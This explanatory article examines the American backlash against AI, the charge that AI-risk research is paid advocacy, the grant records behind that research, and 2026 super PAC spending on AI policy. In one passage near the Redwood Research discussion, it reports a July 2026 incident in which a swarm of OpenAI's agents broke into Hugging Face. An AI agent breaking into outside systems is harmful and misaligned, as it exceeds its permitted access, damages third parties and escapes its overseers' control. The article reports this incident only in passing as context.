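# The backlash against AI and the charge that AI-risk research is paid advocacy

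## The two debates and the accusation that connects them

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) grew quickly in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Residents fought the construction of data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI systems, and politicians of both parties turned against the companies behind them. Over the same period, an older and smaller dispute intensified about the researchers and campaigners who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and who depend heavily on a few wealthy donors. Critics say that the donors' money or philosophy explains the warnings, and some say that paid campaigns also created the public hostility. Most of the evidence on both debates is American and may not apply to other countries.

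### What the opponents of AI object to

The anti-AI backlash is public opposition to AI, AI companies or their infrastructure, expressed in polls, protests, local votes and boycotts. Data centres are its most visible target. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania newsroom, reports that political scientists and organisers who follow the protests see no single ideology behind them. The same local grievances recur: electricity bills, scarce water, noise, land use, tax breaks, and distrust of technology companies and the billionaires who own them. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) points out that Data Center Watch has ties to 10a Labs, a company that gathers intelligence for AI firms. The count may be generous,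 because a business that sells warnings about opposition may have an incentive to overstate it.

Other complaints go beyond the building sites. Entrepreneur magazine lists worry about AI's effects on children. An essay in The New Republic, *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics*, puts lost jobs first and partly blames the industry for the public mood because its executives keep predicting mass unemployment. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren making nearly the same complaint about the power of a handful of dominant companies.

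None of this depends on believing that AI might escape human control. A homeowner can fight a data centre over her electricity bill and still think talk of extinction is absurd. But the two worries do overlap in the population. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll which found that most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

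### AI-risk research and effective altruism

AI-risk research is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. AI-risk organisations are the nonprofits, institutes and campaign groups that do this work or argue for policies that draw on it.

One example of the technical side is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda from before the chatbot boom (Critch and Krueger, 2020). It sets out 29 research directions, including ways to inspect the inner workings of an AI system, to teach it what a person wants, and to shut it down or hand control back to people. Critch and Krueger also worried about social conditions, such as developers racing one another to deploy unsafe systems. They wrote that the AI of 2020 was too limited to threaten human survival, but they were concerned about what might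 follow.

The worry is much older. Alan Turing raised it in the 1950s, as the philosopher Peter Singer recalls in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a reply to the Trump administration's attacks. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and an online community called the rationalists formed around him.

Much of the early money for the field came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces EA to Singer's 1972 argument that distance makes no moral difference. If you should ruin your clothes to save a drowning child in front of you, you should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. GiveWell, which measures how much good charities do, started in 2007. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William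 MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Some effective altruists then applied the same reasoning to distance in time. Their view, longtermism, gives great weight to people who do not exist yet, which makes preventing extinction seem to do an exceptional amount of good per dollar.

Money and careers tie the movement to the field. The best-known grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often to work on safety. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), although neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, identifies as an effective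 altruist. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most prominent donor until his conviction for fraud, was an early investor in Anthropic.

EA and AI-risk research remain distinct. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI has. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim can be checked against grant records.

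### Four claims under one name

The funding charge is the accusation that AI-risk organisations say what their donors or their ideology require. People use it to make four different claims, and each would produce different evidence if it were true.

The bias claim is that money or ideology determined what AI-risk researchers conclude. Critics on the right emphasize ideology. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, called the thinking behind the push for AI safety deep-rooted and "pretty dystopian", and that a memo on the same theme circulated in the White House in September 2026. In industry, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

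Critics of the industry make a more detailed version of this accusation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp locate the bias in effective altruism's method, which multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake. By this method, a one per cent chance of losing a trillion future people counts as much as ten billion certain deaths, which outweighs any present injustice. Müller and Spielkamp object that the one per cent is an opinion, because nobody has observed the repeated trials needed to measure it.

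If money determined conclusions, researchers with EA grants should rate the danger higher than equally expert researchers without them, and some should change their minds when their funding changes. But funders may simply choose researchers who already share their views. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the hostile newsletter amuseonx, is an example of the charge rather than evidence for it, but it makes a useful comparison to a patron who need never instruct a painter because he commissions only painters whose work he already likes. Such a patron would enlarge one school of painting without changing anyone's style. A list of grants would look the same whether the money changed researchers' views or went to people who already held them. Yudkowsky began his warnings before EA took shape, so EA money cannot have produced them, though it may well have determined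 how many people took them up.

According to the capture claim, warnings about AI risk help leading AI companies by producing rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A company with billions in revenue can absorb the cost of tests and licences that would put a start-up out of business. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, has made this accusation against Anthropic, and he speaks for part of the industry as well as for the right. Academic critics of the companies also make the claim. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects their arguments that talk of extinction also advertises the power of the product and attracts recruits and investors. The paper adds that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests this way.

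If the capture claim were true, leading companies would lobby for the rules that AI-risk organisations propose, those rules would weigh mainly on smaller firms, and executives would welcome staff talking about doom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the warnings seriously, disputes the last prediction. Writing as thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he says that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, and that the most worried feel they must resign to speak. This is a fair test of the claim, though a company might like the message and still want to control who delivers it. Political donations are another test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections but must name its donors) that supports pro-AI candidates. That donation would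 be odd if OpenAI stood to gain from strict rules.

The manufactured-opposition claim is that paid campaigns created public hostility to AI. This is usually called astroturfing, which means presenting a paid or centrally organised campaign as a spontaneous citizens' movement. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, blamed foreign "dark money" for some of the protests, and *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) found the idea spreading among technology investors, many of whom have a stake in AI. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a giant data centre in Utah, accused local groups of acting for China but later said he had no evidence, as Richards (2026) recounts in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*. In the conservative press, Townhall's *The Anti-Data-Center Movement Is the New War on Fossil Fuels* (2026) points to left-wing activists and their funders.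 Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, makes a milder claim that doesn't require anyone to have been paid. He blames negative coverage and "doomers", a hostile label for people who think AI may cause catastrophe. The left seldom claims that opposition to AI is manufactured and instead accuses the industry of fakery.

If money created a movement, it should have reached the groups before the protests started, and there should be little opposition in places where nobody spent anything. Money that arrives later is much weaker evidence. The Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive protest, has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups planning campaigns around data centres and AI. Yet *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement*, its appeal to other donors in Common Dreams, describes a movement with almost no institutional money. Both can be true if the movement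 grew first and attracted donors afterwards. Timing matters for foreign propaganda too. OpenAI banned a cluster of probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded.

The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as discrimination by automated systems. It comes mainly from the left and civil-society groups. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and other researchers objected that it favoured speculative dangers over harms already under way. Müller and Spielkamp add that talk of a far-off catastrophe suits AI companies because it threatens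 no current business model. The Trump administration and the companies have little use for the distraction claim, because it is an argument for regulating AI today. If the claim is right, coverage, grants and bills on present harms should shrink as talk of extinction grows, though both could grow together if the total attention paid to AI is not fixed.

### Where the claims conflict

Each claim could be true while the others are false. Talk of extinction could distract from present harms even if every AI-risk researcher were sincere and right about the danger. Capture requires only that a company find honest research useful, so it could happen even if no researcher were biased. And proof of bias would not settle whether AI is dangerous, because a donor's interest is a reason to check an argument that may turn out to be sound.

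Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. The capture claim is that AI-risk organisations work, knowingly or not, for the leading AI companies. One version of the manufactured-opposition claim is that the same organisations are stirring up a revolt against the data centres those companies need. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI chief executives were in a panic over that revolt by August 2026.

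Both claims allege a scheme, so supposing that a sales pitch misfired doesn't rescue them, because that would be a blunder. Such a blunder may well explain part of the backlash, though. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, writing as ewerickson in *AI CEO's Are Their Own Worst Enemies*, believes in a Chinese-funded campaign against data centres but thinks that AI executives also frightened the public themselves with their remarks about lost jobs and the end of the world.

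The distraction claim is also hard to reconcile with the claim that opposition to AI is manufactured. If talk of extinction draws attention away from electricity bills and jobs, it should weaken a backlash that depends on complaints about them.

### How the two debates could affect each other

Even a false accusation can change the course of a debate. Five effects seem possible here, and several could occur at once.

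The charge may lower trust in the warnings, and that appears to be its purpose. Forlini writes that opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI. Richards makes a similar point about the protests, where dissent is easier to dismiss when it is said to have a foreign sponsor. The charge lowers trust only if people who learn who paid for a warning believe it less than people who do not.

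The accusation may also merge ordinary opponents of AI and risk researchers into one camp. Trump has written that people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for the neighbourhood are "the same people" who warned about climate change, and that they work for hostile interests. Mother Jones reproduced the post in *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). On this view, a resident who worries about her water supply is judged by the reputation of a philosophy she may never have heard of.

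In 2020, Critch and Krueger listed politicisation among the ways society might fail to deal with AI risk. Discussion could get worse once opinions on the subject follow party loyalty, as American opinions on climate change do. They also listed alarmism, since too many false alarms would teach people to stop listening, and cited work suggesting that climate scientists understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers respond to attacks in the same way, political pressure would lead them to understate AI risk, the opposite of what critics of their funding allege.

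Bristow and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, argued that views on AI have never divided neatly into two sides. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The left and the right each included people who feared uncontrollable AI and people who were sceptical of that fear. In their 2024 text, they judged that the dispute had not entirely become a party-political one, and warned that describing it as two-sided could help make it so. Hawley and Warren's agreement suggests that views on AI still do not fully follow party lines.

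Attacks on the warnings may instead draw attention to them. Robinson said in November 2026 that people had become curious about EA, citing attendance at a conference in New York. But his job is to support the movement, and other events were attracting attention at the time. For example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that drew more than 100 million views. The public could also pay more attention to the warnings but trust them less.

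Another possible result is that the accusers are accused of being paid too. Jackson and Totoni write that Build American AI, a group associated with Leading the Future, recruited social media influencers to campaign for data centres, and that journalists have accused it of running fake accounts. Employees of AI companies organised the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations with the message that AI billionaires are buying elections. If the public believes both accusations, it may decide that nobody in the argument speaks independently.

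Finally, alliances between AI-risk organisations and the backlash may make the charge more believable. Some of the pressure to form them comes from the left. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026), an article in The American Prospect, challenged AI-safety advocates to sacrifice some of their other preferences if they believe their own warnings. An organisation that responded by putting money or staff into fights over data centres would gain local allies. But its critics could then point to a documented payment from the AI-risk world to a protest group, which is the kind of evidence they most need to support the claim that the opposition is manufactured.

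## Grant records: who pays for research on AI risk

Anyone can trace a good part of the money behind AI-risk research. Grantmakers publish databases of their grants, usually with the recipient, sum, date and a line about the purpose. American nonprofits also file public tax returns each year. A private foundation, typically set up by a rich family to give its money away, must list every grant on its return. A charity that raises money more widely lists its grants to other organisations but can keep its donors' names off the public copy. The returns often appear a year or more after the money moved, so the most recent totals come from funders' own annual letters and interviews.

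### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder. Its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no staff, and the couple work with Coefficient instead, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a conversation with Tuna at Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025.

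Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Alexander Berger, that Coefficient has given $7 billion so far and will probably give $2 billion in 2026. Berger said it had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025. The 2025 total must therefore have been under $1 billion, and the outside donors must have supplied more than a fifth of it.

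Only a small part of this money goes to AI. In a September 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp put the grantmaker's support for AI safety research at $336 million. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* gives the same figure and describes it as 12 per cent of what Moskovitz and Tuna have given. But the page also puts their giving at over $4 billion, which would make the share about 8 per cent. The site's numbers are rough, since it is machine-compiled and its profile of Coefficient has a quality score of 55 out of 100. On either percentage, about nine-tenths of the money went to other causes. For the movement's largest donors, at least, that fits Zachary Robinson's statement that effective altruists have given much more to global health than to AI, but the other causes include animal welfare as well as medicine.

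Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of the internet telephone company Skype, is the other large individual donor. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed $34.33 million in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, he has given more than $150 million to AI safety over his lifetime, and about $44 million of the $51 million he gave in 2024 went to AI safety. Longterm Wiki estimates that Coefficient spent about $50 million on AI safety that same year. It also estimates Coefficient's share of all external funding, which presumably means money from outside the AI companies, at about 60 per cent.

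Those estimates cannot all be right for 2024. Even if Coefficient and Tallinn had been the only funders, Coefficient's share would have been 53 per cent, and there were others. The 60 per cent figure makes more sense as a share of all funding over the years, because $336 million is 60 per cent of $560 million. On that reading, Coefficient and Tallinn together supplied more than four-fifths of the total.

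The Future of Life Institute (FLI) became rich from a gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a large holding of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. He expected FLI to raise between $10 million and $25 million from the tokens because so few people were trading them. FLI sold them for nearly $500 million, according to TodayOnChain. That is more than Coefficient had given to AI safety by 2025. Other accounts value the gift at $665 million, perhaps because they use the market price on the day he gave it.

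Buterin has since criticised FLI for turning from the technical work he had expected to political advocacy. He worries that political action on that scale could have authoritarian results, though some of FLI's work encourages him. His complaint is evidence against the view that AI-risk organisations simply say what their donors require. But Buterin gave everything at once, so FLI does not need to please him to stay open. An organisation that must ask the same funder for money every year or two is less free to disagree with that funder.

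Governments and companies also fund research on AI risk. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offers grants of up to £1 million and cloud-computing credits from Amazon, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp list industry, venture capital and philanthropists among the project's backers, so not all of the money is public. OpenAI has offered grants for research on the safety of superhuman systems since 2023. The AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, whose salaries don't appear in grant databases. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, writes that Open Philanthropy funded alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

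### Weiss-Blatt's tallies

Critics usually take their totals from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She wrote in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, at the end of that year, that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI existential risk" ecosystem since 2014. Her sources were the grantmakers' websites and two public collections of grant data, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The other funders she named were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future Fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. She left out grants for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

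Half a billion dollars is a plausible figure for what she set out to count. It is close to the $560 million implied by Longterm Wiki's estimates, but both figures probably come from the same public databases, so one can't be used to confirm the other.

Weiss-Blatt's total later passed $1 billion because she added one gift, the $665 million in cryptocurrency that one man gave to FLI. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left it out. Adding it gave her about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, though the first sum is closer to $1.2 billion. The gift makes up more than half of the lower total.

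AI-risk organisations received this money but had not necessarily spent it, so whether it belongs in the total depends on whether the question is about funding received or money spent. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders* puts FLI's grants to others at just over $25 million, though it shares much of its text with Longterm Wiki and has the same weaknesses. FLI has spent more than that, because it also pays for its own staff and campaigns, but a reader who hears "over a billion" may well imagine that a billion dollars has already been spent.

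The gift also contradicts the claim in Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of FLI's funds. Since Buterin gave $665 million, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion to reach that share. Her percentage may describe FLI's early years.

In November 2025 David Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, but the larger total does not support that claim. Roytburg describes Weiss-Blatt's billion as money for efforts "to study or mitigate" the danger, which includes laboratory research that few voters will ever hear about. Longterm Wiki estimates that 68 per cent of Coefficient's AI-safety spending in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. An alarming test result can make headlines, and some researchers hope that it will, but Weiss-Blatt's total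 does not separate spending on persuasion from the rest.

Weiss-Blatt argues that the whole ecosystem is "top down" and not a grassroots movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that Weiss-Blatt's own map shows hundreds of separate university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, which share a vocabulary without necessarily coordinating. Grant records partly support both of them. Many of these groups do have the same few funders, as Weiss-Blatt says, but that doesn't prove they follow the same instructions.

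The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the half-billion dollars for a different reason: spent on malaria prevention, it could have saved 100,000 lives, which works out at $5,000 a life. His objection doesn't depend on anyone having been dishonest, but it does assume that the money bought little or no protection from AI.

### How the total changes with what is counted

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as AI-risk research. In 2023 Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* quoted a *Politico* investigation which found that Open Philanthropy had given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, Georgetown University's CSET and other think tanks that advise Washington. Someone counting only technical research on AI would exclude all of this money, while someone measuring influence on policy would include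 the AI part and could argue for some of the biosecurity part, because one feared use of AI is to help design a biological weapon. A project to look for new viruses in sewage is hard to call AI-risk research, though it may be in the same grant category.

Grant money that passes through several organizations is easy to count twice. Good Ventures' $5 billion and Coefficient's $7 billion are largely the same dollars, since Coefficient recommends grants that Good Ventures then pays. Adding them to get $12 billion would overstate the total by several billion. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, notes that FLI gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. A tally that included both Buterin's gift to FLI and the Center's income would count that $500,000 twice. The Long-Term Future Fund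 also collects donations and passes them on in small grants. If a larger grantmaker is among its donors, only one of the two payments should be counted. Weiss-Blatt does not explain in her 2023 article how she treated such cases.

Counting promised money also inflates the totals. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its Future Fund left some promised grants unpaid, so a list of its announcements overstates what recipients got. The conservative Bull Moose Project found that a network of donors around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a *New York Post* story that presented these sums as what "doomers" have been spending. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the story and calls it deceptive. Coefficient's gifts to every cause since it began come to $7 billion, and its AI-safety grants were a few hundred million by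 2025. The $5.9 billion must therefore include spending on causes remote from AI risk, such as malaria nets or farm animals. The $37.8 billion is money that people have said they will give away, for purposes they may not yet have chosen.

Pirate Wires, which is hostile to effective altruism, reports that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave $1.25 billion in 2025. That is a plausible total for all their causes, but it can mislead a reader who takes it for AI spending. If the proportions in Coefficient's earlier giving still held, the six spent perhaps a tenth of that or less on AI.

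These figures may soon have become outdated, because spending on AI is rising. In November 2025, Coefficient granted $36 million to Redwood Research. That is almost three-quarters of what Longterm Wiki estimates Coefficient spent on AI safety in all of 2024, though the grant may cover several years.

These sums are small compared with the budgets of the companies whose products the research concerns. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a little-known compilation, estimates that training one leading model cost $388 million, more than Coefficient's recorded AI-safety grants up to 2025. Globaia also estimates that the world spends $200 to $1,200 on making AI more capable for every dollar it spends on making AI safer. The range is so wide because a lot of company research does both. For example, teaching a chatbot to follow instructions reliably removes some dangers and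 also makes it a better product.

The comparison is good evidence that donors don't dominate AI research as a whole. It is weaker evidence about whether they dominate the small field of AI-risk research, where a grant too small to matter to OpenAI can fund an entire institute.

### Stakes in Anthropic and the Redwood grant

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. In its more specific form, the capture claim is that donors who own part of one AI company are paying organisations that ask for rules on all of them. Anthropic's critics say it wants rules that would favour it. Anthropic answers that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

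How serious this conflict is depends on who owns the shares now. If the two men kept them, each could profit personally from regulation that hurt Anthropic's rivals. If they gave the shares to charity, they would no longer profit personally, but the charity's budget would still rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Selling the shares would end the conflict from the date of sale. Grant databases don't cover private shareholdings, though a foundation's tax return would list any shares it owned. Coefficient declined to comment for the Inquirer's article, and Tallinn did not respond.

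Tallinn co-founded FLI in 2014, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, as Weiss-Blatt herself writes in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a stake in it cannot explain why either donor became interested in AI risk, though it could still affect which policies they prefer today. Moskovitz's interests are more mixed than the charge suggests, because he made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, competes with Anthropic.

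Coefficient helped Redwood Research get started and still finances it. Redwood was also one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When Smith asked whether safety infrastructure like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger said that it "clearly would not". He added that government institutes do some similar work but have trouble keeping staff.

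Someone at OpenAI could therefore complain that Redwood, its investigator, depends on money from an early investor in OpenAI's main rival, and that Coefficient is, in Smith's words, "a favorite of Anthropic executives". Someone who distrusts OpenAI could worry instead that Redwood went easy on the company that had chosen it. Neither suspicion is evidence about the quality of the investigation, which a reader can test only by checking the report against the logs or the other investigator's findings.

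### The $40 billion projection

A much larger conflict of interest may be coming. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. If a rise in Anthropic's share price funds the next round of safety grants, the recipients have some reason to want the price to go up.

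In the original interview, however, Berger was working from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated in May 2026 that the two listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger said that if donors spent 10 per cent of this each year, as she had assumed, they would spend around $40 billion a year (the exact figure is $37 billion). He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, and said it was less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

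American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and at that rate the projected figure would fall to $18.5 billion. Share prices may also fall, and people who have pledged money may delay giving it. The projection covers giving to every cause. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of the money Coefficient would receive, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make up their own minds.

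Others still expect much more money. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicts tens of billions of dollars for the movement's causes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that the money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, and asks what that would mean for democracy. If 5 per cent of $40 billion a year went to AI risk, that would be $2 billion, as much as Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026. Critics who exaggerate the field's wealth today could be about right in a few years, and more of the money would then come from people who made it at AI companies.

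### How the funders answer

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson responded to Sacks by telling Roytburg that the organization backs "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of a technology with enormous potential, and that leaders of both parties share its concern. The spokesperson did not mention the size of its grants, which Open Philanthropy publishes. Berger denied to Smith that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and said that it doesn't have the same personal stakes as the companies. That is true of Berger, a salaried chief executive, but may not be true of his main donor.

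Berger said that Coefficient took up AI about ten years ago because a disaster seemed unlikely but would be enormous. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp agree that this is how the grantmaker reasons, but they don't think it is sensible. Berger now says that the early bets look "quite prescient". He also acknowledged that Coefficient pays for a lot of effective altruism's infrastructure, but noted that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside the movement.

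Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Coefficient's grants for AI governance and policy, gave a more detailed account of its choices in late 2024. Coefficient turns down most proposals, for many reasons, and he warned people against inferring the reason from the refusal alone. Good Ventures had told Coefficient that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. Muehlhauser said that his team took such proposals to other donors, and that millions of dollars were available for good ones. He thought a lack of proposals was the problem, rather than a lack of money. He also pointed to cases where staff and grantees had publicly criticised the leading AI companies.

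One critic close to the field was not satisfied. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the giving the grantmaker influenced, and he suspected that publicly criticising Moskovitz would hurt an applicant's chances. Muehlhauser disputed the percentage, especially for AI policy. Tuna's figure for 2025 suggests the estimate was too high by then, at least across all of Coefficient's causes. But even a donor who supplies three-quarters of the money can leave a gap by avoiding work he dislikes. If he avoids conservative advocacy and few others fund it, the field's policy groups will lean left whatever its researchers believe, and Republicans will have another reason to distrust them.

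### What grant records leave out

Grant records don't show all the money. A donor can pay through a company that files no public return. A donor can also use a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity, and the grant then appears under the charity's name instead of the donor's. The records also miss volunteers who work without grants. Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area, as a loose set of volunteers without the billionaires' backing, so no one would have predicted it from a map of the grants.

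A list of grants is good evidence that an organisation depends on a funder. For example, Weiss-Blatt claims that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's funds. A tax return can confirm or refute that claim, and if it is right, the Center would have struggled to survive without Open Philanthropy. But the return would not show whether the money changed anyone's views.

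The most useful missing documents are the rejected applications, which funders almost never publish. They would show whether Coefficient regularly turned down capable researchers who thought the danger was small while funding weaker ones who thought it was large. Even these records would leave out proposals that researchers decided not to write because they had guessed what the funder wanted to hear.

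## Political and media spending: who pays for campaigns about AI

In the 2026 midterm elections, donors financed two rival sets of political committees, one favouring light regulation of AI and the other strict regulation. These committees try to reach voters directly, few of whom will ever read the research that Coefficient and Tallinn pay for. American election law makes part of the committees' money easier to trace than a research grant but allows the rest to stay secret.

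### What the law makes public

How much the public can learn about a campaign depends mainly on the legal form of the group paying for it. A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name, employer and occupation of everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. It must also list its payments and the candidate each advertisement supports or opposes.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the committee's income and spending from January to March 2026. The committee began the year with $39.3 million. On 11 February it received $25 million from a company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and attributed half of the gift to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It then gave $5 million to Think Big, a sister committee that backs Democrats, $5 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans,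 and $3 million to a Florida committee for state politics. It spent about $350,000 on consultants, lawyers and insurance, and bought no advertisements about candidates itself. To find out who funded a Think Big advertisement, a voter would have to trace Think Big's donors to Leading the Future, then look up Leading the Future's donors.

A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may campaign politically without publishing its donors. When one gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name but not its donors, so the original source of the money can remain unknown.

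A donor's name does not always make clear whether a company is behind the money. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, points out in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that Greg Brockman and his wife give in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, an AI company, is barred from spending money on elections because it is a government contractor, but a legally separate company called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000.

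Companies and groups that employ lobbyists also file quarterly reports with Congress. These list the amounts spent and the bills and agencies lobbied, but they cover only contact with officials, not advertising aimed at the public. Contracts with social media influencers are even harder to find. A super PAC must report what it pays a marketing agency, but the agency's payments to individual creators usually don't appear, and a 501(c)(4) can generally pay for videos about policy without naming the people who make them.

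### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 to help friendly candidates of both parties and punish hostile ones. Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a single national AI framework that would override stronger state laws.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile in an online tracker of political money, shows that the network's federal committees had raised $80.8 million by late November 2026. Four people gave $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each.

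The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million, half of what Greg Brockman reportedly donated, because the $50 million figure was a commitment. In December 2025, Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* described the full $50 million as already secured, but he later backed out of the second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Even a $25 million donation is hard to reconcile with the capture claim.

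Leading the Future has announced much more money than its filings show. It claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026), but its filings showed $50.8 million (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026). By April 2026 the claim had grown to more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Unpaid pledges like Brockman's explain part of the gap. Donations to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), may explain more of it, but outsiders can't check because Build American AI doesn't publish its donors.

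Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta launched its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to fight state regulation of AI. An unsigned website, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), puts Meta's election spending at $1.9 million by late June, but that figure isn't settled and would need checking against campaign finance filings.

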